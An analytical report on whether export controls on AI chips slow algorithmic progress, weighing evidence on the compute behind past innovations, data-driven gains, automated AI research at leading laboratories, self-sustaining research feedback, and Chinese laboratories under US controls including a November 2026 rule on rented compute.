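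However, a very low σ doesn't always favour compute denial. If research needs people and experiments in fixed proportions, chips beyond what the staff can use add nothing, so a rival with spare chips could lose some without slowing down. Laboratories where experiments queue for compute have no such surplus, but a plateau could bring them closer to one by making it easier to find enough compute for full-scale experiments.

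## How much compute past algorithmic advances needed

The estimates of σ disagree mainly because nobody knows whether useful experiments have to be close to the size of the largest models. The amount of compute that past discoveries needed is more direct evidence. If the ideas in today's models came from small experiments, a country with few chips could have found them too.

### Most of the famous ideas were cheap

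The best evidence against the argument from experiments comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which lists 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in their direct predecessors. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper. Where he could, he also recorded hardware capacity, the number of operations per second the researchers' chips could perform.

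The table converts some of his figures into more familiar units. The times assume the chips run at a quarter of their peak speed.

| Innovation | Year | FLOP | Time on eight H100s | Hardware used, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (splits text into tokens) | 2015 | 9 × 10^18 | 1.3 hours | 0.02 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 | 6 hours | 0.09 |
| PTD-P (splits training across many chips) | 2021 | Negligible | – | 485 |
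| FlashAttention (speeds up a core step of the transformer) | 2022 | 6 × 10^20 | 4 days | 2.6 |
| Chinchilla scaling law | 2022 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.7 years | Unknown |
| Multi-token prediction (trains a model to predict several tokens at once) | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 6 years | Unknown |

Barnett asked how many of the 36 advances could still have been developed under strict limits. About half needed no more compute than training GPT-2, a 2019 model, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. Nine took almost no operations, mostly because they are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so a few training steps are enough to test them. Some of those nine, such as PTD-P, still needed many chips.

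He concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, which probably have enough hardware already. Eight H100s is a far harsher limit than any country under export controls faces.

The catalogue is also evidence against the view that experiments must grow as fast as the largest models. The FLOP used for each innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding the nine innovations that took almost no operations. After GPT-4, the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. If both trends are right, the experiments in these papers roughly halved in size each year relative to the largest runs.

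### What the catalogue misses

Barnett counts only the experiments in papers that announced a success, which leaves out failed attempts and preliminary work. The records of Olmo 3 and Moshi suggest that these can take most of a project's compute. Many of the papers tested an idea only on small models and left others to show that it worked on large ones. The catalogue also omits post-training and anything closed laboratories kept secret.

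Barnett therefore calls his totals a lower bound on the compute researchers used. The advances could have needed less than these totals, because researchers with fewer chips would have run smaller trials, stopped weak ones sooner and perhaps looked for different kinds of ideas.

Missing data also weakens the finding about eight H100s. Barnett could find hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 innovations, and figures are missing for ten of the twelve that used the most compute (more than 10^22 FLOP). With complete figures, probably fewer than half of the innovations would fit on eight chips, unless researchers were willing to wait years for results.

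The discoveries that needed little compute are also mostly older. Of the eight catalogued innovations from 2024, seven took at least 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, more than 1,600 times as much as the transformer. The hardware used grew about 2.1-fold a year. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s, and the median among those that need substantial training will take around 10^24 FLOP. Barnett thinks compute caps at that level could slow progress, though developers used 10 to 100 times that much compute to train leading models in 2025.

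A country can probably find 1,000 H100s for a promising project. Whether this gets harder over time depends on how fast its chip stock grows. If the stock grows 3.3-fold a year, like the world's, the country can run more projects of each year's typical size, even after a large one-off cut to the stock. If controls limit the stock to doubling each year, the number of projects it can run falls by about a fifth a year.

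Companies produced 29 of the 36 innovations and universities the other seven. This may mean resources matter more than the totals suggest, although companies also pay better and, as Barnett notes, tend to cite their own work.

### Advances that pay off more at scale

A cheap discovery can still be worth most to whoever has the most chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, is the main evidence that this has happened. Their measure is compute-equivalent gain:

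gain = (compute the old method needs) / (compute the new method needs)

where both methods reach the same result. If the old method takes 6 × 10^20 FLOP to reach a certain loss and the new one takes 2 × 10^20, the gain is 3.

Ho and colleagues estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. To find out where this gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a small transformer and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a fixed loss. They tried different optimisers, ways of encoding word order and ways of keeping the numbers inside the network stable. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2.

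The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains, with the move from the older LSTM design to the transformer among them, predicts a 21.7-fold combined gain, but making the changes together gave a 7.9-fold gain. Including published estimates for better data, better tokenisers and one further design change brings the total to about 76-fold, which is still nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000.

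Gundlach and colleagues then tested whether the gains grow with scale. They trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million, and fitted

loss = 1.9 + a/C^b

to each family's best results. C is training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can avoid. The exponent b, which measures how quickly extra compute lowers the rest of the loss, was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. To reach an easy target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a harder one, it needed 29 times as much. On these exponents, the transformer's advantage nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute budget grows tenfold.

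A modern transformer and one with its post-2017 components removed had almost the same scaling exponent (0.093 and 0.089). The removed components therefore seem to help about equally at every size, so a developer with few chips can get their full benefit.

The second scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most extra compute into bigger models. The Chinchilla work of 2022 found that model and data should grow together. The two recommendations differ modestly for small training runs and more for large ones.

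Extrapolating to a typical large budget in 2023 (1.3 × 10^22 FLOP), Gundlach and colleagues put the move from LSTMs to early transformers at 352 times and the Chinchilla correction at 3.7 times. Everything they could account for comes to 3,360 times. Because gains multiply, they compare logarithms:

ln(1,309)/ln(3,360) = 0.88

where 1,309 is the combined gain from the two changes. Two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88 per cent of the reconstructed gain.

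### How far to trust the 88 per cent

The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to a compute budget about 100,000 times larger than that of their biggest LSTM runs. Small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimate at that scale. If the gap between the two exponents were up to 25 per cent smaller or larger, with the curves held in place at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain would range from 485 to 35,860 times. The two changes still account for most of the progress across that range. But few people have tried to scale up LSTMs, and better settings for them could narrow the gap.

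In its newsletter, Epoch AI made a similar objection to an earlier version of the work and wanted to see the experiment repeated with much more compute. It gathered from Gundlach that the experiments were so small because of a shortage of compute.

The 88 per cent is also a share of only the progress the study could reconstruct, which excludes data selection, for example. A twelvefold gain from better data, if it multiplied with everything else, would cut the share to about 68 per cent. But the share could also be too low, because Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two papers that estimate gains of 7 times at 10^22 FLOP and 20 times at 10^20. The papers disagree about the size of the gain, but both find that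 it grows with compute.

Gundlach and colleagues infer that algorithmic progress has benefited developers with large budgets more than those with small ones. This does not add a second penalty for having few chips, beyond the smaller training run itself. Suppose that both countries train transformers and one has a fifth of the other's training compute. It is behind by a factor of 5 in transformer compute, and by a factor of about 9 in the compute an LSTM would need to match each country's model. The difference in quality between the two models is the same whichever unit is used.

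Scale dependence matters more for what happens when training runs stop growing. Forethought used the earlier version's larger figures, in which algorithms became 21,400 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025. If compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP per run, the gain would have been only 155 times, mostly from the transformer, and efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every seven.

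So some of the progress that forecasters credit to research came from bigger runs. If a plateau kept runs at a fixed size, that part of the progress would stop for both countries, however many experiments they ran. This weakens premise 4, the claim that better algorithms keep raising capability after bigger runs stop doing so, but doesn't refute it. Runs may already be large enough to make some ideas useful that nobody has found yet.

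### Sorting advances by their need for compute

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, apply the same distinction to chip controls. They call scale-dependent advances compute-dependent and all others compute-independent. From published results, they estimate gains for two compute-dependent advances, 20 to 50 times for the transformer and 7 to 11 times for mixture-of-experts models. The compute-independent advances they studied gave gains of less than 2 times, although FlashAttention also made training two to four times faster without reducing the number of operations.

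They then trained small versions of GPT-2 at two sizes and measured the compute-equivalent gain from each change:

| Change | Class | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
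| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

A value below 1 means the change made training less efficient. The two compute-dependent methods reduced efficiency in the smaller model but barely reduced it in the larger one, which fits the theory. Neither improved efficiency at either size, so the experiment never reached the scale at which they are supposed to help.

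The results for the other group, the three supposedly compute-independent changes, fit less well. Their combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. Sanderson and colleagues describe the gains as slightly smaller in the larger model, which seems to understate the drop. If the decline continued, these changes would help little in a large model. Gundlach and colleagues tested some of the same components over a wider range of sizes and found no such decline, so the drop may come from stopping every run after 50,000 steps.

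Some of the scores also contradict the paper's own formula, under which any method that beats the unmodified version within the same number of steps must score at least 1. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.42, compared with 3.54 for the unmodified version, but its score is listed as 0.96. Multi-query attention has the same problem. The true effect of scale may be stronger than the table shows, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

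Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware controls may slow progress but can't stop it. They add that a laboratory with plenty of compute has an advantage even in finding compute-independent advances, because it can test many more candidates. Barnett's totals don't reflect that advantage, because they measure the compute used for one discovery, not the number of discoveries a laboratory makes in a year.

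### Progress from better data

Algorithms may not be the main source of progress. In its newsletter, Epoch AI guesses that the training compute needed for a given capability has been falling about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50 times. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Their designs don't seem different enough to explain a gain that large. Epoch AI thinks better data explains much of the rest, along with algorithms whose benefits grow with scale. It notes that capabilities rose over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent algorithms can't easily explain.

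Data can substitute for training compute. Researchers trained DistilBERT to imitate a larger model, BERT, and it kept 97 per cent of BERT's performance with about 3 per cent of the training compute. The 3 per cent figure excludes the compute used to train BERT, so the method still required a large training run.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by combining training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025 and scoring the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP per run, switching from the oldest dataset to the newest helped as much as using 12 times the compute, while switching from the oldest recipe to the newest helped only as much as using 3.7 times the compute. Switching both was equivalent to about 15 times the compute, rather than the 44 times expected from multiplying the two gains, so these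 gains overlap as well.

A run of 10^19 FLOP takes eight H100s less than an hour and a half. If progress comes mainly from comparing datasets in this way, export controls will do little to prevent it. Leading companies also spend billions of dollars on data, including tasks for reinforcement learning, and chip controls don't stop a rival from hiring people to write such tasks. But generating synthetic data takes chips. The Olmo 3 team used more than half as many GPU-hours for it as for everything else. Progress from better data may therefore weaken the argument that rivals need chips for experiments, while giving them another use for chips.

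Patel and Han doubt that their ratio holds for large models, because a small model has little capacity and needs carefully chosen text, whereas a large one can learn from almost anything. They also think better recipes were valuable mainly because they made enormous training runs possible, by keeping them stable and within memory limits. Tests on small models don't measure that benefit.

### Predicting large runs from small ones

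A chip shortage can hinder the search for better algorithms because small trials don't always identify the best method for a large run. Kaplan's recommendation is a well-documented example. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of the models Kaplan's team had studied and partly to how it counted parameters. Developers who followed the recommendation would have used several times more compute than they needed. The Chinchilla experiments, which corrected the error, took about 10^23 FLOP, one of the larger amounts in Barnett's catalogue.

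Small trials can also mislead labs about which data to use. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper cited by Forethought, finds that filtering helps when compute is scarce but does harm when it is plentiful. A lab that chose its data using small trials would therefore filter too heavily for a large run. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI.

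The opposite mistake, discarding an idea that would have worked, leaves no record. Suppose a new method's gain grows with compute as quickly as the transformer's gain over the LSTM, but only breaks even at 10^20 FLOP. It would make training 3.6 times less efficient at 10^18 FLOP and 3.6 times more efficient at 10^22 FLOP. On eight H100s, a convincing trial at 10^22 FLOP would take two months, compared with eight minutes for the misleading trial at 10^18 FLOP.

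The transformer itself was easier to recognize as an advance. In Gundlach et al.'s fits, it already beat the LSTM at the smallest scales where they compared the two, and its inventors needed only eight chips to train it.

Evidence from 2026 on how well small trials predict large runs is mixed and mostly indirect. Gundlach's comparison of old and modern transformers suggests that many component changes carry over well to larger scales. In Patel and Han's experiment, the NeoX recipe beat GPT-2's on benchmarks at every scale up to 3 × 10^18 FLOP but scored lower at 10^19. They suspect benchmark noise, because NeoX still predicted text better. Even so, a laboratory that relied on benchmark scores could have picked the wrong recipe after only tripling its compute budget. Forecasts for reinforcement learning are also reliable only over a short range.

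Developers deal with this by testing in stages. In an interview quoted by Sanderson and colleagues, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said that researchers try many ideas on small models, take the promising ones to medium scale, and add those that survive larger experiments to the final recipe. The early stages use little compute, so most of the compute used on each surviving idea goes to the experiments at the end.

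### Where a chip shortage would hurt

Compute has three roles in these studies: finding an idea, confirming that it works at scale, and using it in a large training run. Barnett mostly measured the first, and Gundlach and colleagues mostly measured the third. Their results are compatible. For example, the transformer took a few hours' worth of modern compute to develop, and its advantage over the LSTM then grew for years as training runs got bigger.

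The next table shows how many trials a laboratory could run in a year if it devoted all its chips to them and the chips ran at a quarter of their peak speed. The smaller laboratory has had its compute cut to a fifth. The largest training runs today use about 10^26 FLOP, according to a proposal that Forethought discusses.

| Size of each trial | With 20,000 H100s | With 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
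| 10^22 FLOP | 15,600 | 78,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 156 | 780 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 16 | 78 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1.6 | 7.8 |

In trials at 10^22 FLOP, both laboratories would run out of ideas or staff before they ran out of chips, so denial would barely affect the search for new methods. The smaller laboratory can run only 16 trials a year at a tenth of full scale, so it has to choose them well. If half of the candidates fail at that stage, it might add eight improvements to its recipe while its competitor adds 39, provided the competitor has enough candidates worth testing. Denial slows research most at the stage of confirming ideas, and its effect depends on how often small trials give misleading results.

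Barnett's conclusion therefore holds for a single innovation but not for the rate at which a country produces innovations. It also depends on how much failed work preceded each published success. If the published experiments used only 1 per cent of the compute an innovation required, his median innovation for 2028 would take 10^26 FLOP, as much as one of today's largest training runs.

A compute shortage may delay the discovery of scale-dependent ideas without preventing it. Forethought argues that such ideas become more obvious as compute grows, because their advantage eventually exceeds the gains from carefully tuning the old method. Even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale. If so, a country that reaches a given scale two years late would find the ideas that work at that scale about two years late, and probably with less effort.

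A plateau makes this head start less valuable. While the largest runs keep growing, the leading country is the first to reach scales where new ideas start to work, and its rival reaches them later. If the largest runs stop growing, the rival eventually reaches the same scale and can search among the same ideas, though the leader can still test more of them each year.

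## Automated AI research in practice

Testing more ideas each year also takes more labour to propose them, write the code and interpret the results. Leading laboratories already run large numbers of AI systems to do some of this work, and their reports give some idea of how much research they get from their chips.

### What the laboratories report

Anthropic has published the most detailed measure of automated AI research. Favaro and Wright, of its Anthropic Institute, divided the company's model research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how automated it was. By their September 2026 figures, Anthropic's model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of this work, meaning that it does the task under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. About 30,000 agents, which are copies of a model working through tasks on their own, were running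 at a time.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It published only aggregate shares, as Tadepalli points out, so outsiders can't check which tasks it counted. A share of staff time is also a poor measure of speed. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and helped with nothing else, the staff would get through the same mix of work only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74).

Staff surveys give much higher figures. In Anthropic's April 2026 report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, employees estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. For that to fit with the 26 per cent, Claude would also have to make them about three times as fast at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and cite a METR survey of technical workers that found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic has based some of its safety judgements on similar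 evidence. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees when it concluded in February 2026 that its model couldn't easily replace entry-level researchers. The model had already reached the top of the scale on most of the formal tests.

The amount of code produced is also inconclusive evidence. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but people still have to review them, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this review has become the bottleneck.

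OpenAI announced in September 2026, in a post called *Research acceleration*, that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. How much labour the agents save depends heavily on whether an intervention was a sentence of advice or an hour of debugging.

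Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration in its overall progress. It estimated that reaching one through staff productivity would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a much lower guess, that staff working about five times as fast would be enough. If progress rises as a fixed power of staff speed, a fourfold gain makes progress 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate and 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's. This is largely the old disagreement about σ, so better productivity surveys alone won't resolve it.

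*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, says outsiders' evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

### An outside test

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for the NeurIPS conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A repeat of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

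Two papers are a tiny sample, and researchers may judge someone else's answer to their own question harshly. But company tests show similarly uneven results. Cunningham and colleagues report that leading models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, where a score shows whether each change helped, but fail most complex debugging problems.

So far, AI agents running on these chips do engineering more reliably than they do good research. Engineering is also the labour that a country short of chips can most easily get from people. If agents stayed at this level, a lead in chips would help, but the side with fewer chips could make up some of the difference by hiring engineers.

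### What automated discovery costs in compute

Some automated systems find improvements to language models. One is Population Evolution, which Peng, Zhang and colleagues built at Meta and describe in *Discovered, Not Designed* (2026). In this system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 repeatedly edits the code that defines and trains a small, 185-million-parameter language model. After each edit, the system trains the model from scratch and measures the result.

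Five searches run side by side, each using 2 or 5 per cent of the training data, and share what they find. An edit that also helps in at least two of the other searches moves on to two tests with about 10 per cent of the data. If it passes both, the system tries it on the full set of 97 billion tokens. Peng and colleagues compared this with a direct search that tested every edit on the full set, giving both methods the same total compute:

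| | Staged search | Direct search |
|---|---|---|
| Edits tried in each of five searches | 100 | 14 |
| Full-size training runs | 39 | 70 |
| Edits that raised accuracy by at least 1% | 13 | 0 |
| Best gain in accuracy | 2.48% | 0.92% |

These are relative gains. The best edit raised average accuracy on seven sets of questions from 40.25 to 41.25 per cent. It adapted a known technique, averaging the model's parameters over the last fifth of training. The other successful edits also adjusted existing methods.

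A complete search took thousands of GPU-hours (company policy prevented disclosure of a more exact figure), compared with more than 400,000 for the study of reinforcement learning by Khatri and colleagues. Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so each full-size run here needed about 10^20 FLOP, a millionth of what today's largest runs use. The same system searched for better reinforcement-learning algorithms in hundreds of GPU-hours. Its best algorithm scored slightly below the unmodified one on new coding tasks (23.10 against 23.26 per cent).

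The GPU-hours cover training and testing the small models, but not running GPT-5.5. The five searches made a total of 500 edits. For GPT-5.5 to use as much compute as the experiments, each edit would have needed between 2 and 20 GPU-hours of inference, which seems far too much for one change to a program. Nearly all the compute in this system went to experiments.

The balance inside the leading companies could be quite different, because their agents work for hours at a time. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what the companies spend on running AI researchers. As a rough guide to scale, if each of Anthropic's 30,000 agents used one full H100-equivalent, together they would use less than 2 per cent of the 1.7 million that OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

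Peng and colleagues ran each method only once, so luck may account for some of the difference between them. They also tuned the starting settings for the small tests but not for the full-size runs, where tuning would have cost too much, so some edits may have improved on the full-size baseline only by making up for poor settings. In a parallel experiment with a model that handles images and text, all 57 edits that produced a score at full size passed, which suggests the baseline was easy to beat.

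Any country under export controls could run this search. Testing in stages also made far better use of the same chips, which matters most to a laboratory that has few of them. But only one in three edits that passed at 10 per cent of the data went on to succeed at full size. Repeating just the 39 full-size runs at 10^24 FLOP each, only a hundredth of the compute used in the largest training runs, would occupy 5,000 H100s for a year. Automation makes candidate ideas easier to produce but does not reduce the compute needed to confirm them, so a lead in chips would matter more at that stage as the supply of ideas grew.

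### Whether AI researchers are worth their chips

The more serious objection to the argument from automated research is that a chip running an AI researcher can't run an experiment at the same time. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* holds that laboratories are short of compute for experiments, not researchers. It quotes a member of Google DeepMind's Gemini team, who guessed that the programme would go about five times faster with ten times the compute. The article concludes that laboratories shouldn't run any copies of an AI researcher if its ideas are no better than those of the best human researchers.

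That conclusion holds only if labour can hardly replace experiments at all. Suppose a laboratory's research effort depends equally on staff and experiments. Suppose also that if it turned all its research chips over to AI researchers, they would do ten times as much work as its present staff, at exactly the same quality. The research equation then gives the best division of chips, assuming no penalty for working in parallel and units in which E and L start out equal:

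| σ | Best share of chips for AI researchers | Speed of research, compared with running none |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0% | 1.0 times |
| 0.5 | 16% | 1.3 times |
| 1 | 45% | 1.7 times |
| 2 | 90% | 3.0 times |

Unless σ is very low, copies no better than the staff are still worth running, because extra labour gets more out of the remaining experiments. But the objection is correct that the gains will be modest when σ is between 0.5 and 1. The *AI 2027* forecast allocates 6 per cent of compute to AI researchers and 35 per cent to experiments, which is close to the split for a σ of 0.5.

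OpenAI's behaviour also counts against the objection. The company said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started below 1 per cent, and it may still be small. But OpenAI could have used those chips for experiments, and evidently thought the agents were worth more. Its choice is evidence of what it expects from the agents, and the results may fall short.

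AI systems may also be starting to meet the magazine's condition that their ideas be better. Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, models released in 2025 did better half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. However, this was the company's own test, and choosing well between options is easier than finding a worthwhile question. Kirgis and colleagues tested something closer to finding a question.

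How much a rival loses by having fewer chips depends partly on why copies of a model are useful. If the benefit comes from the number of copies, it depends directly on the number of chips. If it comes mainly from better judgement, a few copies of an excellent model might provide most of it, and a rival with an equally good model would lose much less.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself

An early lead in chips could grow without any further chips if the feedback from better AI to faster research were strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for this that uses the Epoch Capabilities Index:

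return to research × research gain per index point × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both have been tripling each year, so the return is 1. The 6.5 is the number of index points a developer gains by multiplying algorithmic efficiency by about 2.7. With these values, the condition requires each index point to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent (1/6.5). One more point of capability then raises research effort by about 15 per cent, which eventually raises efficiency by about the same amount and so adds another point.

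Their estimate of the present figure is about 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any productivity gain from AI. If productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff said, the average gain per point is

4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9%

The fourfold figure comes from a survey about Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are for Opus 4.8, so the calculation combines figures for two different models. A doubling of productivity, the top of METR's range, would give about 4 per cent per point. The gain in staff productivity also overstates the gain in research effort, because labour is only one input.

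Two other considerations suggest that the condition could be closer to being met. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, which an average would hide. If the whole fourfold increase had come with the last eight points, for instance, the recent gain would be about 19 per cent per point and the condition would already hold. The threshold is also uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate they list, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent.

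Cunningham and colleagues also propose a different method, which suggests the threshold is much further away. In this method, the research gain per point equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by a number that measures how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Estimates from 2023 put that number between 0.15 and 0.3, so for the gain to reach 15 per cent, running AI researchers would have to take between half and all of research spending. They believe the share is still low, though OpenAI's 100-fold increase shows that it can change quickly.

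Below the threshold, the feedback still magnifies a lead. At 9 per cent per point, a country with 10 per cent more research effort than its rival would eventually have algorithms about 24 per cent more efficient, compared with 10 per cent without feedback, but its lead in years would not grow. Above the threshold, the gap in capability would keep widening, and a small early lead could become decisive.

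Acceleration might also stop soon after it starts, because AI systems may be good at improving only some parts of training. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes that each use half of the total resources. If AI reduces one process's use to zero, overall efficiency only doubles, and further work on that process achieves nothing. Similarly, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. A country with more chips would reach such limits first, but its rival could reach them later, so the lead would be temporary.

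### Efficiency, capability and the number of chips

Cunningham and colleagues' calibration uses a single number to represent everything an AI system contributes to research. Tadepalli splits that contribution into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, how much research a given amount of inference compute produces on those tasks. He asks under what conditions progress would keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and a fixed human staff.

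Efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI systems do their tasks ever faster, but the tasks that still need people limit the overall pace. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, so the amount of AI labour stops growing.

Efficiency and capability each have a return, and acceleration requires both to be above 1. The efficiency return is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Tadepalli estimates it by dividing the yearly growth of efficiency by that of research labour, which gives 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. The capability return measures how quickly automation lifts the limit set by human-only tasks. He infers it from METR's time horizons. Based on his estimate of how research work divides between short and long tasks, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent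 of the work that previously only people could do. He estimates the capability return at 3.45.

Efficiency therefore barely passes, and the margin of error is wide. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values, and both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of them. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. Uncertainty about efficiency growth accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty in the result, more than all the other inputs combined.

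One of the four estimates that Tadepalli averages is far below the rest. It comes from the work of Gundlach and colleagues, and it counts only the algorithmic gains that don't depend on scale, which it puts at about 9 per cent a year. If that figure were right, the efficiency return would be only about 0.1. The estimate may not be a good guide, because it measures training efficiency and Tadepalli's model needs inference efficiency. But it is the most relevant of the four if a plateau stops training runs from growing, and it suggests that a plateau could make self-sustaining acceleration much less likely.

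In Tadepalli's equations, a lead in chips matters if efficiency is the bottleneck, because research effort then eventually becomes proportional to the number of chips running AI researchers. If capability is the bottleneck, research effort becomes proportional to the number of human researchers, and extra chips add almost nothing. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of his draws, so the country with more chips usually has the advantage in this model.

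How far the lead grows depends on the efficiency return, r. Suppose one country has d times as many chips as another and neither gets any more. If efficiency is the bottleneck and r is below 1, the equations imply that the ratio between the two countries' efficiency eventually settles at

d^(r/(1 − r))

A country with five times its rival's chips would end up 5 times as efficient as the rival if r is 0.5, and 25 times if r is two-thirds, although getting there could take a very long time. If r is above 1, the efficiency ratio has no limit. One estimate of r is 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52, which is too wide to tell whether the advantage would be modest and permanent or would grow without limit.

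The model omits compute for experiments and training. Including experiments would make acceleration harder, since agents with a fixed number of chips would have to wait for results. It would also make chips matter when capability is the bottleneck, because human researchers need experiments too. Tadepalli treats superhuman judgement only as higher efficiency on existing tasks, which leaves out one way forecasters expect an explosion to happen.

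His model never reaches full automation either. Anthropic has described a future in which AI systems improve themselves and only compute limits the pace, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says of such systems, "We are not there yet". If they arrive, a cut in compute will slow research by the full d^λ.

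## Chinese laboratories under chip controls

China is the closest thing to a test of research under a chip shortage, because its laboratories have worked under American export controls since 2022. The test is messy because Chinese companies have stockpiled chips, rented them abroad and used smuggled ones, and the American government has tightened its rules but also at times loosened them.

### Four years of controls

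The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, issued the first restrictions in October 2022. Nvidia then designed the H800, a chip for China that stayed within the limits. BIS tightened the restrictions a year later with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since then, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). In December 2024 BIS extended the controls on chipmaking and added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips depend on. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences worldwide, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing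 Commodities* (2026) made sales to China of the H200, an improved H100, possible case by case. China has in effect blocked imports of that chip to encourage companies to use domestic ones, according to Hindustan Times.

Chinese laboratories could still rent computing capacity throughout the controls. BIS had advised that export rules did not cover selling this capacity as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user. After 2023 many Chinese developers turned to data centres abroad, especially in South-east Asia, as AFP reported in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

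### The rule on rented compute

BIS released a rule against this practice on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes its terms). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if they know that it gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", or plans to. TPP (total processing performance) is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 that gives

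989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

and 12 million divided by 15,800 is about 760 chips. The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence, according to the law firm WilmerHale in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

A cluster just under the limit can still run early tests of research ideas, but it cannot confirm them close to full scale. Running at a quarter of their peak speed, 760 H100s could complete nearly 600 trials of 10^22 FLOP each in a year, or nearly six of 10^24. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the size of today's largest, would take 17 years.

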